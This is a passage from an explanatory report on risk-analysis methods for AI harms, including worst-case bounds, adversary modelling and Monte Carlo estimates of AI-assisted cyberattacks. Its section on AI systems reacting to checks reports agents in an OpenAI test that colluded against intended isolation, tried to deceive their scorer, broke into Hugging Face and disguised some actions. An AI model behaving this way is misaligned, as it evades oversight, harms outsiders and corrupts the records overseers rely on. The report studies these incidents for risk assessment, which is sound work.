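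The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, or WASH-1400, estimated the probabilities of accidents at US reactors. It took about three years and cost roughly $4 million. The most severe accident in its summary would have killed about 3,300 people soon afterwards, close to the worst-case figure from 1957, but the study also estimated its probability, at one in a billion per reactor per year. The team concluded that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. Reviewers found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for the summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and human errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The valve caused a small leak of the kind the team had warned about, so the study's ranking of the dangers was more useful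 than its exact probabilities.

An agency that insists on probabilities may ignore risks it cannot quantify. Farber (2011) points out in *Uncertainty* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because nobody could quantify the risk. A worst-case bound on the damage would have been better than leaving the attacks out.

The Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the rules for US environmental impact statements, tried requiring worst-case analysis. Under its 1978 rule, an agency that lacked important information and couldn't reasonably obtain it had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. Courts enforced this strictly. In 1983 an appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to consider the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay. Other courts required worst-case analyses for spraying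 herbicides on forests in Oregon, although the agencies thought serious harm very unlikely. Agencies complained that an opponent could always imagine something worse.

The council withdrew the requirement in 1986. The old rule had required agencies to look for the worst case but did not specify when they could stop. Under the new rule, agencies still had to discuss low-probability catastrophes, but only where the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and did not rest on pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989.

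The UK government assesses each national risk using a reasonable worst case, a standard that loosely limits how extreme the scenario can be. Under internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and based on background information. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The register covers 95 risks and rates each for likelihood and impact. For example, it lists a 5–25% chance within five years of a pandemic in which an unknown germ makes up to half the population ill.

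In 2021 the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. According to the Academy's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023), the government asked, among other things, whether a single worst case per risk was enough. The Academy's *Building resilience* concludes that serious risks need several scenarios. Different forms of the same emergency can call for different responses, so a plan for the most severe form may not work for a milder one. A single scenario can also leave out the combined risk from its variants. Suppose the worst flood has a 0.2% annual chance of costing 1,000, and ten lesser floods each have a 5% annual chance of costing 100. The worst flood adds 2 to the expected annual loss, and the lesser ones add 50.

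Before Covid-19, British planners had relied too much on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and had planned to cope with the disease more than to prevent its spread, according to NHS Providers' (2024) summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings. Mark Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government had worried too much about how likely the reasonable worst case was and too little about what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* says that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of people would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, but still did not act in time. On either account, the worst-case estimate did not lead to a timely decision, and it might have helped to agree in advance on what evidence would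 trigger which action.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended a wider range of scenarios, and the register had already begun to include variations of a scenario that need different planning, as the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* notes. The Academy went further and advised the government not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, because it is so hard to estimate for some risks. That advice suits a government that has to prepare for many emergencies at once, but it is less help to a hospital that can afford only one of two precautions and needs to know which danger is more likely.

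The register offers little to copy for AI, because the government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden event, and assesses it by a separate method. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the minister pointed to this separate treatment (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

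### The argument over precaution

The main objection to worst-case analysis, which the American courts had run into, is that people can always imagine a worse case. A vivid disaster can also distract people from how unlikely it is. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) adds that precaution in its strongest form forbids every course of action, because doing nothing carries risks too. For example, a hospital that bans an AI agent for fear of misuse loses the agent's help in finding the hospital's security holes.

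Defenders of precaution reply that maximin is meant for special circumstances. Sunstein describes three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set out: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gaining more than the safe option offers, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who knew nothing about the odds would take the second. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, which answers the complaint about unlimited imagination. But Sunstein observes that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves a judgement about its probability.

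Sunstein then takes up four objections. He considers the weakest to be that the rule is trivial, because it is easy to defend when safety costs almost nothing, but real precautions are seldom that cheap. Economists have also claimed that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely risk-averse, and some argue that probabilities are always available because people's choices imply them. He rejects both claims. A person can pick a ball from an urn without knowing the mix of colours, and the pick reveals nothing about the mix. He finds the strongest objection to be that complete ignorance is rare. A regulator can often say that the chance of a catastrophe is, for example, above 1% and below 5%.

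Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the decision-maker would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Under maximin, a government would ban it, although most governments could easily absorb the loss. In an earlier essay, *Maximin*, Sunstein concluded that the rule is generally bad for regulators but attractive in some cases, such as when very bad outcomes are more probable than usual or when nobody can assign probabilities.

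This is a sensible compromise for AI. Experts' estimates of AI risk are poor but rarely useless, and even a rough range will often rule out some options. To answer the complaint about hidden probabilities, the analyst can write down the cut-off, for example excluding any event the team considers less likely than one in 10,000 a year, so that others can challenge it.

### OpenAI's test of an open-weight model

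In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. A developer can't recall such a model, and attackers can remove its safety training, so tests of the released version may be a poor guide to its most dangerous use. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it.

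They set the limits of plausibility by assuming an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of capability in both fields. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

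The altered model performed worse than o3 overall. It improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. On exercises that imitate a real network, every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI used these findings in its decision to release gpt-oss.

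This is a weaker kind of worst case than the hospital group's. The bank's cap guaranteed that needless orders could not exceed $2.4 million. Wallace and his colleagues instead made the model as dangerous as they could and measured the result, so a more skilled team, or a state with a larger budget, might produce something worse. A search like this gives a lower bound on the true worst case, but the analyst wants an upper bound. It can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but how much to trust a reassuring result depends on how thorough the search was.

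The researchers acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the worst case because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter in an attack. They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts would probably deter an attacker who has to stay hidden on a live network, but not one who is searching published code for weaknesses, so the bound depends on which attacker the analyst assumes. The comparison with rival open-weight models was more cautious, because the team did not give those models the same dangerous training and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

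The researchers themselves point out another drawback of comparing a release with existing models. If each new open-weight model scores 3 points above the last, and every developer considers 3 points tolerable, ten releases will raise the level by 30 points without anyone having approved that increase. The analyst therefore also needs a fixed limit.

Later work on open-weight models, such as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), cites the study, but citing it does not independently confirm the result. The result has also aged, because newer models have overtaken o3 and people who kept copies of gpt-oss can apply better tools and training methods to it every year. A bound for an open-weight model has to allow for those future attackers, because the developer cannot add a safeguard to copies already on other people's computers.

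## When an adversary has to be modelled

The hospital group in the last section could keep a ransomware loss to $30 million only if the attackers didn't destroy its backups first. A gang that has heard about the backups might look for them, which wouldn't happen with a computer fault. A study needs an adversary model if the source of the harm would act differently knowing the defence, and if that would change which option is best.

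An analyst can save money by modelling an opponent only when the opponent's response could change which option is best. Nearly all criminals adapt to some extent, so modelling an opponent whenever criminals would react would mean doing so in almost every study of misuse. In many of those studies, the same option is best however the criminals respond.

### Two routes into a hospital

Suppose criminals have two ways into a hospital's network. Route A is a fake email to staff, which causes damage of 100 if it works. Route B is a phone call to the help desk in a cloned voice, which causes damage of 80. Each route has a success rate of 0.5, and 90% of past attempts used route A. (These numbers are invented.) The hospital can afford to lower the two success rates by 0.4 in total. It could spend everything on email and cut route A's success rate to 0.1, or divide the money equally and cut both rates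 to 0.3.

If the criminals keep to their old habits, the expected loss per attempt is:

Everything on email: 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80 = 13

Equal division: 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 80 = 29.4

Now suppose the criminals pick whichever route would do more expected damage. Once the hospital has strengthened its email, they will phone instead, and the expected loss will be 40 (0.5 × 80). Under the equal division they will stay with email, and the expected loss will be 30 (0.3 × 100). This reverses the ranking. The record of past attempts was accurate, but it described what criminals did when both routes were equally open.

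The hospital can do better than either plan if it is willing to divide the money unevenly.

| How the hospital divides the money | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Loss if habits stay the same | Loss if criminals switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 13 | 40 |
| In proportion to past attempts | 0.14 | 0.46 | 16.3 | 36.8 |
| Equally | 0.30 | 0.30 | 29.4 | 30 |
| So that both routes promise the same damage | 0.27 | 0.33 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

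Balancing the routes gives the lowest loss against criminals who switch, because they gain nothing by switching. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found the same pattern for a defender protecting several sites. The defender should concentrate money where it has the most effect if the threat is chance, but spread it to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an opponent. Dividing the money in proportion, which Golany and colleagues describe as common practice, is not the best policy in either case. Their result assumes that each extra dollar buys as much protection as the one before. If later dollars buy less, some spreading can make sense against chance as well.

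A rough estimate of how the criminals will respond is enough for the hospital to choose between concentrating and balancing. If a share f of them pick the more damaging route and the rest keep their habits, putting everything on email leads to average damage of 13 + 27f per attempt, which exceeds the 26.7 from balancing once f passes about 51%. The hospital can therefore put everything on email if it is confident that only a fifth would switch, but should balance if it is confident that four-fifths would.

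How quickly criminals switch routes also matters. If the hospital reviews its defences once a year, the email defence costs an average of 17.5 per attempt when all the criminals take ten months to switch, and 35.5 when they take two. AI agents will probably shorten that time, since a gang with a capable agent has less to learn before it tries something new.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts argued about the same problem in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The new US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took up probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for nuclear reactors, and analysts often reduced it to a formula:

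Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Some risk scores multiply threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that using such scores can lead to money being spent in the wrong places, partly because the three factors often rise and fall together.

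For example, suppose a hospital's security team is short-staffed in half of all weeks. Criminals attack in 20% of those weeks and succeed 80% of the time, but never attack in a normal week, when they would always fail. An analyst who averages each factor separately gets a 10% threat and a 40% vulnerability, and multiplies them to get a 4% weekly chance of a successful attack, when the true chance is 8%. A second hospital with a steady 10% threat and 60% vulnerability has a 6% chance, so this method would make the second hospital look riskier when the first one is.

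The largest test of the approach was the DHS's first bioterrorism assessment, completed in 2006, which ranked 28 pathogens by expected deaths. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk*, part of the National Academies' critical 2008 review, describes the model as an event tree, a diagram that branches at each of 17 stages of an attack. At each stage where the terrorists had a choice, such as the target, the model picked a branch at random, using probabilities from experts. The tree for a single pathogen could have up to 350 million paths.

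The DHS also rescaled the results so that the average risks of all the pathogens added up to 1, and left the scaling factor out of its report. Readers could see which pathogen ranked highest but not how many deaths to expect, so they could not compare the risk with the cost of a defence.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a commentary, Parnell, Borio and other members of the review committee (2008) objected that the model treated terrorists' choices as chance events, like earthquakes, even though terrorists choose the best means they can find to reach their goals. They imagined applying the same method to the attacks of 2001. Experts would have given one small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

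This analogy is weaker than it sounds, because the total risk is the sum over all combinations of target and weapon, so each one can reasonably have a small probability. The stronger objection is that terrorists look for weaknesses, so the probability of each attack should change whenever the defences do. Parnell and colleagues wanted models that work out the terrorists' best action instead of taking its probability as an input. The DHS updated its assessment in 2008, but they say none of the changes would have altered the committee's verdict on the method.

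Ezell and four co-authors then defended the approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). They called expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. In their view, every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, a natural disaster or a machine failure.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns of the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work. He chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might trust the defender's experts and choose whatever they consider most likely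 to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox show this with an example that could describe two ports.

An attack on the eastern port has a 30% chance of success, and an attack on the western port has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both. The attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack on the western port would work, and attack the eastern port if it wouldn't. The defender therefore can't assume that the western port is the target, or the one to defend, just because an attack there is more likely to succeed.

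| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths if the defender protects only the western port | Expected deaths if the defender protects both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the western attack would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox calculate the middle row (540,000 lives saved against 576,000), and the other rows follow from their figures. They recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable probabilities that the attacker's possible knowledge allows. Here that means protecting both ports. This is the maximin rule from the previous section applied to probabilities, and it can likewise lead to a worse average result. For example, if only the first two rows are possible and the defender thinks the chance that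 the attacker can do the research is below 62.5%, protecting only the western port is better on average.

Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because he will then sometimes call off an attack that would have failed. Their own numbers don't support this. When he can research both, he attacks less often, but the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when he can find out nothing.

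In the other main example, a good record of past attacks can mislead the defender, who sees only the totals. The attackers also know which of them are well trained.

| Attackers | Successes with method X | Successes with method Y |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Y works better than X for both groups of attackers. X looks about four times as dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers nearly always use it. If the defender blocks X and the attackers move to Y, they will succeed roughly twice as often. Records of AI-assisted crime could have the same flaw if the most skilled gangs all favour one method, or if only some gangs have a capable agent.

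Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim.

A counterexample is enough to refute the claim that attackers are no different from earthquakes, but it doesn't show how often the formula gives bad advice in practice, and all of Brown and Cox's examples are invented. They cite research in which experts predicted political events slightly worse than chance, yet their own method also needs experts to judge what an attacker might know. By 2023, the National Academies were listing both probabilistic assessment and game theory as methods for analysing the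 risk of nuclear terrorism, and the DHS was still using event trees.

An analyst with a small budget can avoid much of this dispute by asking experts to estimate the attack probabilities separately under each defence. An expert asked only what share of attempts will use email may repeat the historical 90%, so the analyst should ask what the share will be a year after the hospital has strengthened its email defences. The expert then has to consider how attackers would respond. If the attackers may know something that nobody on the panel does, the analyst can try a range of shares and check whether the best option changes.

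### Four ways to model an adversary

The fees below are guesses that assume the same $300 an hour as before. The cheapest method that could settle the choice should come first.

| Method | What the analyst has to supply | Approximate fee |
|---|---|---|
| Table of attacker choices | A specialist's view of how each kind of attacker would respond to each defence | $4,800 (two people for a day) |
| Defender-attacker game | The routes, their success rates and damage, and the attackers' goal | $12,000 (one modeller for a week) |
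| Adversarial risk analysis | The same, with ranges for the attackers' goals, knowledge and costs | $31,000 (one modeller for two weeks, three specialists for a day) |
| Human play | People who know how the attackers and defenders work | $48,000 (the earlier estimate for a war game) |

**A table of attacker choices** has a row for each defence and a column for each kind of attacker. In each cell, the specialist writes how that attacker would respond to that defence, including by giving up, and the analyst works out the loss. Suppose 40% of the attempts on the hospital come from automated mailings that never change, and 60% come from gangs that would all use the phone if the hospital strengthened its email. Putting everything on email would lead to an average loss of 28 per attempt (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40), so the hospital should balance its defences. If the specialist can say only that gangs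 make between 40% and 75% of the attempts, the average loss from putting everything on email is between 22 and 32.5. Either option could then be better, and finding out more about the gangs may be worth the money.

**A defender-attacker game** replaces the specialist's judgement with a calculation. For each defence, the modeller finds the attacker's best response, then picks the defence that leaves the defender with the smallest loss. Cox recommended models of this kind, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. If the attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible, the problem is:

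min_d max_a L(d, a)

Here d is a defence, a is an attack and L is the expected loss. For the two routes into the hospital, the answer is 26.7. A computer can solve the same problem for hundreds of routes, too many for a table. Parnell and colleagues also suggest adding a third move, in which the defender responds to the attack with what the earlier spending bought, such as spare computers or backups.

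A game can also represent deterrence, which doesn't apply to accidents. Suppose the criminals will attack only if they expect to cause damage of at least 28. If the hospital balances its defences, the expected damage is 26.7 by each route and the criminals give up. If it divides the money equally, the expected damage by email is still 30, so they attack.

Sometimes the defender cannot divide a defence, such as when one security team can watch only one route at a time. If watching a route cuts the success rate of attacks on it to 0.1, the team should watch email on a random 58% of nights and the phones on the rest. The expected loss is again 26.7, as long as the criminals can't find out the schedule.

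The weakest part of a game is its assumption about the attackers' goal. Suppose a successful phone call does damage of 80 but earns the criminals only 15, because it shuts down computers without giving them any data to sell. Criminals who want money would stay with email even after the hospital had strengthened its email defences, and the loss would be only 10. A modeller who assumes that they want to maximise damage would still recommend balancing, with a loss of 26.7. That assumption gives a safe upper limit on the loss but may predict the criminals' behaviour poorly.

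**Adversarial risk analysis**, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks set out in 2009, treats the attackers' goals, knowledge and costs as uncertain. Rios and Rios Insua apply it to counterterrorism. The analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation in which each draw is a possible attacker, and works out what that attacker would do against a given defence. The analyst uses the share of draws in which the attacker chooses each route as that route's probability, repeats this for every defence, and picks the defence with the lowest expected loss.

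Suppose criminals who use email would have to pay to learn to phone, and the experts put that cost anywhere between 0 and 40, with all values equally likely. After the hospital strengthens its email, these criminals can expect to gain 30 more by phoning than by emailing, so the three-quarters whose cost is below 30 will switch. The expected loss is 33.3, and the hospital should balance its defences between email and phone. If the experts' range is 0 to 90, only a third will switch, the expected loss is 22, and the hospital should put everything on email. This method replaces a question about behaviour with one about costs, which may be easier to answer, but the result still depends on the experts' range.

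The reasoning also has no natural end, because the criminals' choice depends on what they expect the hospital to do, which depends on what the hospital expects of them, and so on. In practice the analyst has to cut it short, for example by assuming that the criminals treat the hospital's defence as fixed. The National Academies consider the method best suited to a few opponents whose goals and abilities the analyst knows fairly well, and hard to use for opportunistic terrorists. That could be a problem for AI misuse, where many of the possible attackers are unknown to the analyst.

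**Human play** is worth considering when nobody can list the attackers' options, because a player can think of a new route. The other three methods select only from routes that somebody has already written down.

### When no adversary model is needed

An analyst doesn't need to model an adversary when the risk is an accident. If the hospital started checking its syringe orders, the faulty purchasing agent in the last section would not respond by ordering more gloves. The analyst can use past failure rates, as long as nobody could cause the failure on purpose. But if a criminal could feed the agent false stock counts, they could use the same fault to attack the hospital.

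Many defenders face both accidents and attacks. Zhuang and Bier (2007) modelled a defender who divides money between protection against natural disasters and protection against terrorism, where only the terrorists respond to the defences. Some precautions work against both accidents and attacks, such as backups that let a hospital restore its records whether a fault or a gang wiped them. If backups are worth buying for the faults alone, the hospital can buy them without modelling the gang.

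Opportunists who don't adapt can also go into an ordinary probability model. Someone who sends the same email to every hospital in the country won't study the defences of any one of them. The analyst can check whether attackers adapt by looking at what happened after an earlier defence was introduced. If attempts by other routes stayed level, each route's past share of attempts is probably a fair guide to the near future.

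Even then, an attacker who fails at one hospital may succeed at the next. The first hospital can ignore that, but a government cannot, and neither can an AI company that counts everyone's losses. If one hospital's email defence only sends the gang to another that is just as vulnerable, it has not reduced the total harm.

Finally, the analyst can skip the adversary model if a tolerable bound on the loss holds against every attacker. The bank's spending cap limits the loss to $2.4 million whether the purchasing agent is faulty or under a criminal's control. The hospital's 26.7 is also such a bound, but only for the two routes on the list. If criminals could also bribe an employee, and the bribe had a 50% chance of causing damage of 90, the expected loss from that route would be 45.

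### When the AI system itself reacts

The analyst has to treat an AI system as a separate party if it acts differently depending on what it can find out about the checks on it. This means judging whether its behaviour under one set of checks reliably predicts its behaviour under another, which doesn't require settling whether it has intentions.

The clearest evidence that it may not be comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received, by mistake, a task that could not be completed as intended.

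The agents soon had a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a published paper about the test and concluded from it that the automated scorer would also check how they got their answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the simple cheat would have worked. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. It seems to METR that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

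In terms of the hospital example, the agents thought one route was closed and moved to another that did more harm to outsiders. Their mistaken belief about the check mattered as much as a real check would have. An analyst modelling an AI agent therefore needs to consider both how its supervision works and what the agent could read or infer about it, including from published papers.

The incident also casts doubt on treating test runs as independent. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a 1% chance of breaking a rule, about 12 would break it on average, and almost never more than 25. Once agents can share what they find, one discovery can spread to hundreds of them, so a simulation that assumes independence will badly understate the tail risk.

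Even the records of a test may be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of what they did, though always on a small scale. Where possible, analysts should rely on logs that the agent cannot alter.

METR's findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which were often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the agents' activity. Because the findings come from a single incident, in which one of the models was unusually persistent, they show that AI agents can react to checks, but an analyst can't use them to estimate how often another system would.

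A company can test its own agent for such reactions by giving it the same tasks with different information about the checks. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 2 of 200 runs when its instructions mention a monitor, and in 14 of 200 when they say there is none. The company then knows that the agent's behaviour depends on what it has read. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the agent might have ignored the instructions or recognised the test.

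The company still has to ask whether the agent's reaction would change its decision. Suppose the agent's misuse of a permission would cost 100 a year without safeguards. A monitor would cut that to 10 if the agent behaved as before, but only to 70 if the agent found ways around the monitor. Removing the permission would cut it to 40 in either case. The company should choose the monitor only if it thinks the chance of the agent getting around it is below 50%. If removing the permission cut the loss to 5, it would be the better choice whatever the agent did, and the company would not need to model the agent's reaction.

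## When Monte Carlo simulation is appropriate

The company choosing between adding a monitor and removing a permission only needed to know whether one probability was above 50%. But many decisions depend on several uncertain numbers at once, such as how many gangs will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed and how much damage each success will do. If the worst case is intolerable and no simpler argument settles the choice, a Monte Carlo simulation can show how these uncertainties combine.

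Monte Carlo simulation suits a risk that meets three conditions. First, the analyst can write down the chain of events that leads to the harm. Second, somebody can give a defensible range for every number in the chain. Third, the source of the harm either doesn't react to the defences or reacts in a way the model includes. The hospital group's purchasing agent meets all three, because it develops faults at some rate, staff notice them after some number of days, and the bank caps the spending. A gang that switches from email to the phone meets the third condition only if the model includes that switch.

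Some AI risks do not meet the first condition. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as job losses, which build up through many small effects. They also say that a wholly new kind of AI attack would need a different approach, because people can't list the steps of an attack they haven't imagined.

An analyst who needs only the average result can sometimes skip the simulation. If the inputs are independent and the model only multiplies them, multiplying their averages gives the average result. Simulation becomes useful when the decision depends on the spread of results, or when the inputs interact.

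### A small model

Suppose 20 gangs each make 5 attempts a year on the hospitals of one region. (These numbers are invented.) An attempt has a 30% chance of getting into a network. From there it has a 20% chance of reaching the patient records, and then a 10% chance of locking them before anybody notices. The expected number of successes is:

20 × 5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6 a year

Each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, so if the 100 attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

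1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

Now suppose the five inputs are median estimates, and the experts are 90% sure that each true value lies between half and double its estimate. The table shows the results the simulation converges to after many draws, assuming the inputs are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale).

| Result | Fixed inputs | Uncertain inputs: average | Uncertain inputs: middle 90% of draws |
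|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.13 to 2.8 |
| Chance of at least one success | 45% | 48% | 12% to 94% |

The average number of successes rises from 0.6 to 0.9 because doubling an input adds more than halving it takes away. It would have stayed at 0.6 if the five figures had been averages instead of medians, so the analyst has to ask the experts which they mean.

The simulation's range is also much narrower than the range from a worst-case analysis, because independent inputs almost never reach their extremes together. The model gives 0.02 successes a year with every input at its low end and 19 with every input at its high end. If the regional health authority would pay for a shared emergency team at more than 2 expected successes a year, the simulation gives about a 10% chance of exceeding that threshold.

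Analysts often change one input at a time to find out which deserves more research. In this model, doubling any single input adds 0.6 successes, so someone who added up five such tests would expect doubling all the inputs to add 3, but it adds 18.6. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, found the same habit in research on the value of flexible investments, where fewer than 1% of publications mention methods that vary all the inputs together.

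Monte Carlo filtering needs no extra draws. The analyst sorts the existing draws into those above and below the decision threshold, then compares the inputs of the two groups. If the draws above a threshold of 2 successes have far more gangs than the draws below it, but about the same number of attempts per gang, the number of gangs is the better input to study.

### SaferAI's method, step by step

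SaferAI's models have the same parts as the small model, plus a figure for damage. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could draw in new criminals as well as speed up existing ones. They first estimate the risk without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and an expert's review, and then estimate how AI changes each input.

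**Steps.** For the cyberattack models, SaferAI took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. Murray and colleagues kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. If an attacker must complete several steps, the model multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several routes will do and the attacker can try them all, the chance that at least one works is:

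P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

In the small model, the 30% chance of getting into the network could come from a fake email that works 20% of the time and a software flaw that works 12.5% of the time. But if trying one route ruins the other, the attacker has to choose, and the chance is at most 20%. Expected successes then fall from 0.6 to 0.4, even though the estimates for the two routes haven't changed.

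The experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. For ransomware attacks on small businesses carried out without AI, SaferAI started from a 50% chance that the attacker can run code on the victim's machines (range 20% to 90%), a 70% chance of gaining administrator access (25% to 90%) and a 90% chance of collecting the files (75% to 95%). Multiplying the best guesses gives about a 32% chance that all three steps succeed. The experts then repeat the exercise for increasingly capable AI systems, each defined by the hardest benchmark task it can reliably solve.

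**Fitted distributions.** SaferAI fits a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers it uses a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b, and an average of:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Experts find it easiest to name the most likely value, but this can be far from the average. If the damage from an attack is most likely $200,000 but could be anything from $100,000 to $1.5 million, the average is $400,000. Multiplying the most likely values of three inputs this lopsided would give an eighth of the right answer.

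For each draw, the computer picks one expert at random and takes every input from that expert's curves. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt, and another expects 30 gangs with a 0.9% chance. At 5 attempts per gang each year, they expect 0.15 and 1.35 successes a year, an average of 0.75. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each input, half the draws would combine one expert's number of gangs with the other's success rate, which neither expert believes, and the average would drop to 0.6.

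The computer draws a value for each input, multiplies the values and repeats the process. The results omit chance variation from year to year. Including it would require a second round of draws for each set of inputs. In the small model, a set of inputs that gives 2.8 expected successes a year still leaves a 6% chance of none in a given year.

### What the nine cyberattack models found

SaferAI ran its models for two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws taken from programmes that pay people to find them. The second was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both. Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios at the first level, and Murray and colleagues found that they were significantly higher still at the second.

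The separate inputs show some effects that are not visible in the totals. At the first level, AI raised the chance that an attack succeeds in every scenario except data theft by small criminal groups and espionage by states. Ransomware attacks on large companies became more likely to succeed even though their expected losses fell, and the language model's reasons suggest that the losses fell because it estimated lower ransoms. Data theft was no more likely to succeed, but it and phishing by amateurs had the two largest increases in the number of attacks.

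No single input (attackers, attempts, success rate or damage) drove the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change, because the simulated experts expected the police and a shortage of equipment to hold attackers back. Of the steps in an attack, AI helped most with getting into a network, running code there and doing the final damage. The four inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the totals, so studying only one of them would not reduce it much.

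These findings deserve less confidence than their detail suggests. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one model, and even they made mistakes. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Experts who disagreed with the group also showed only a weak tendency, on average, to give wider ranges, although a stronger one might be expected.

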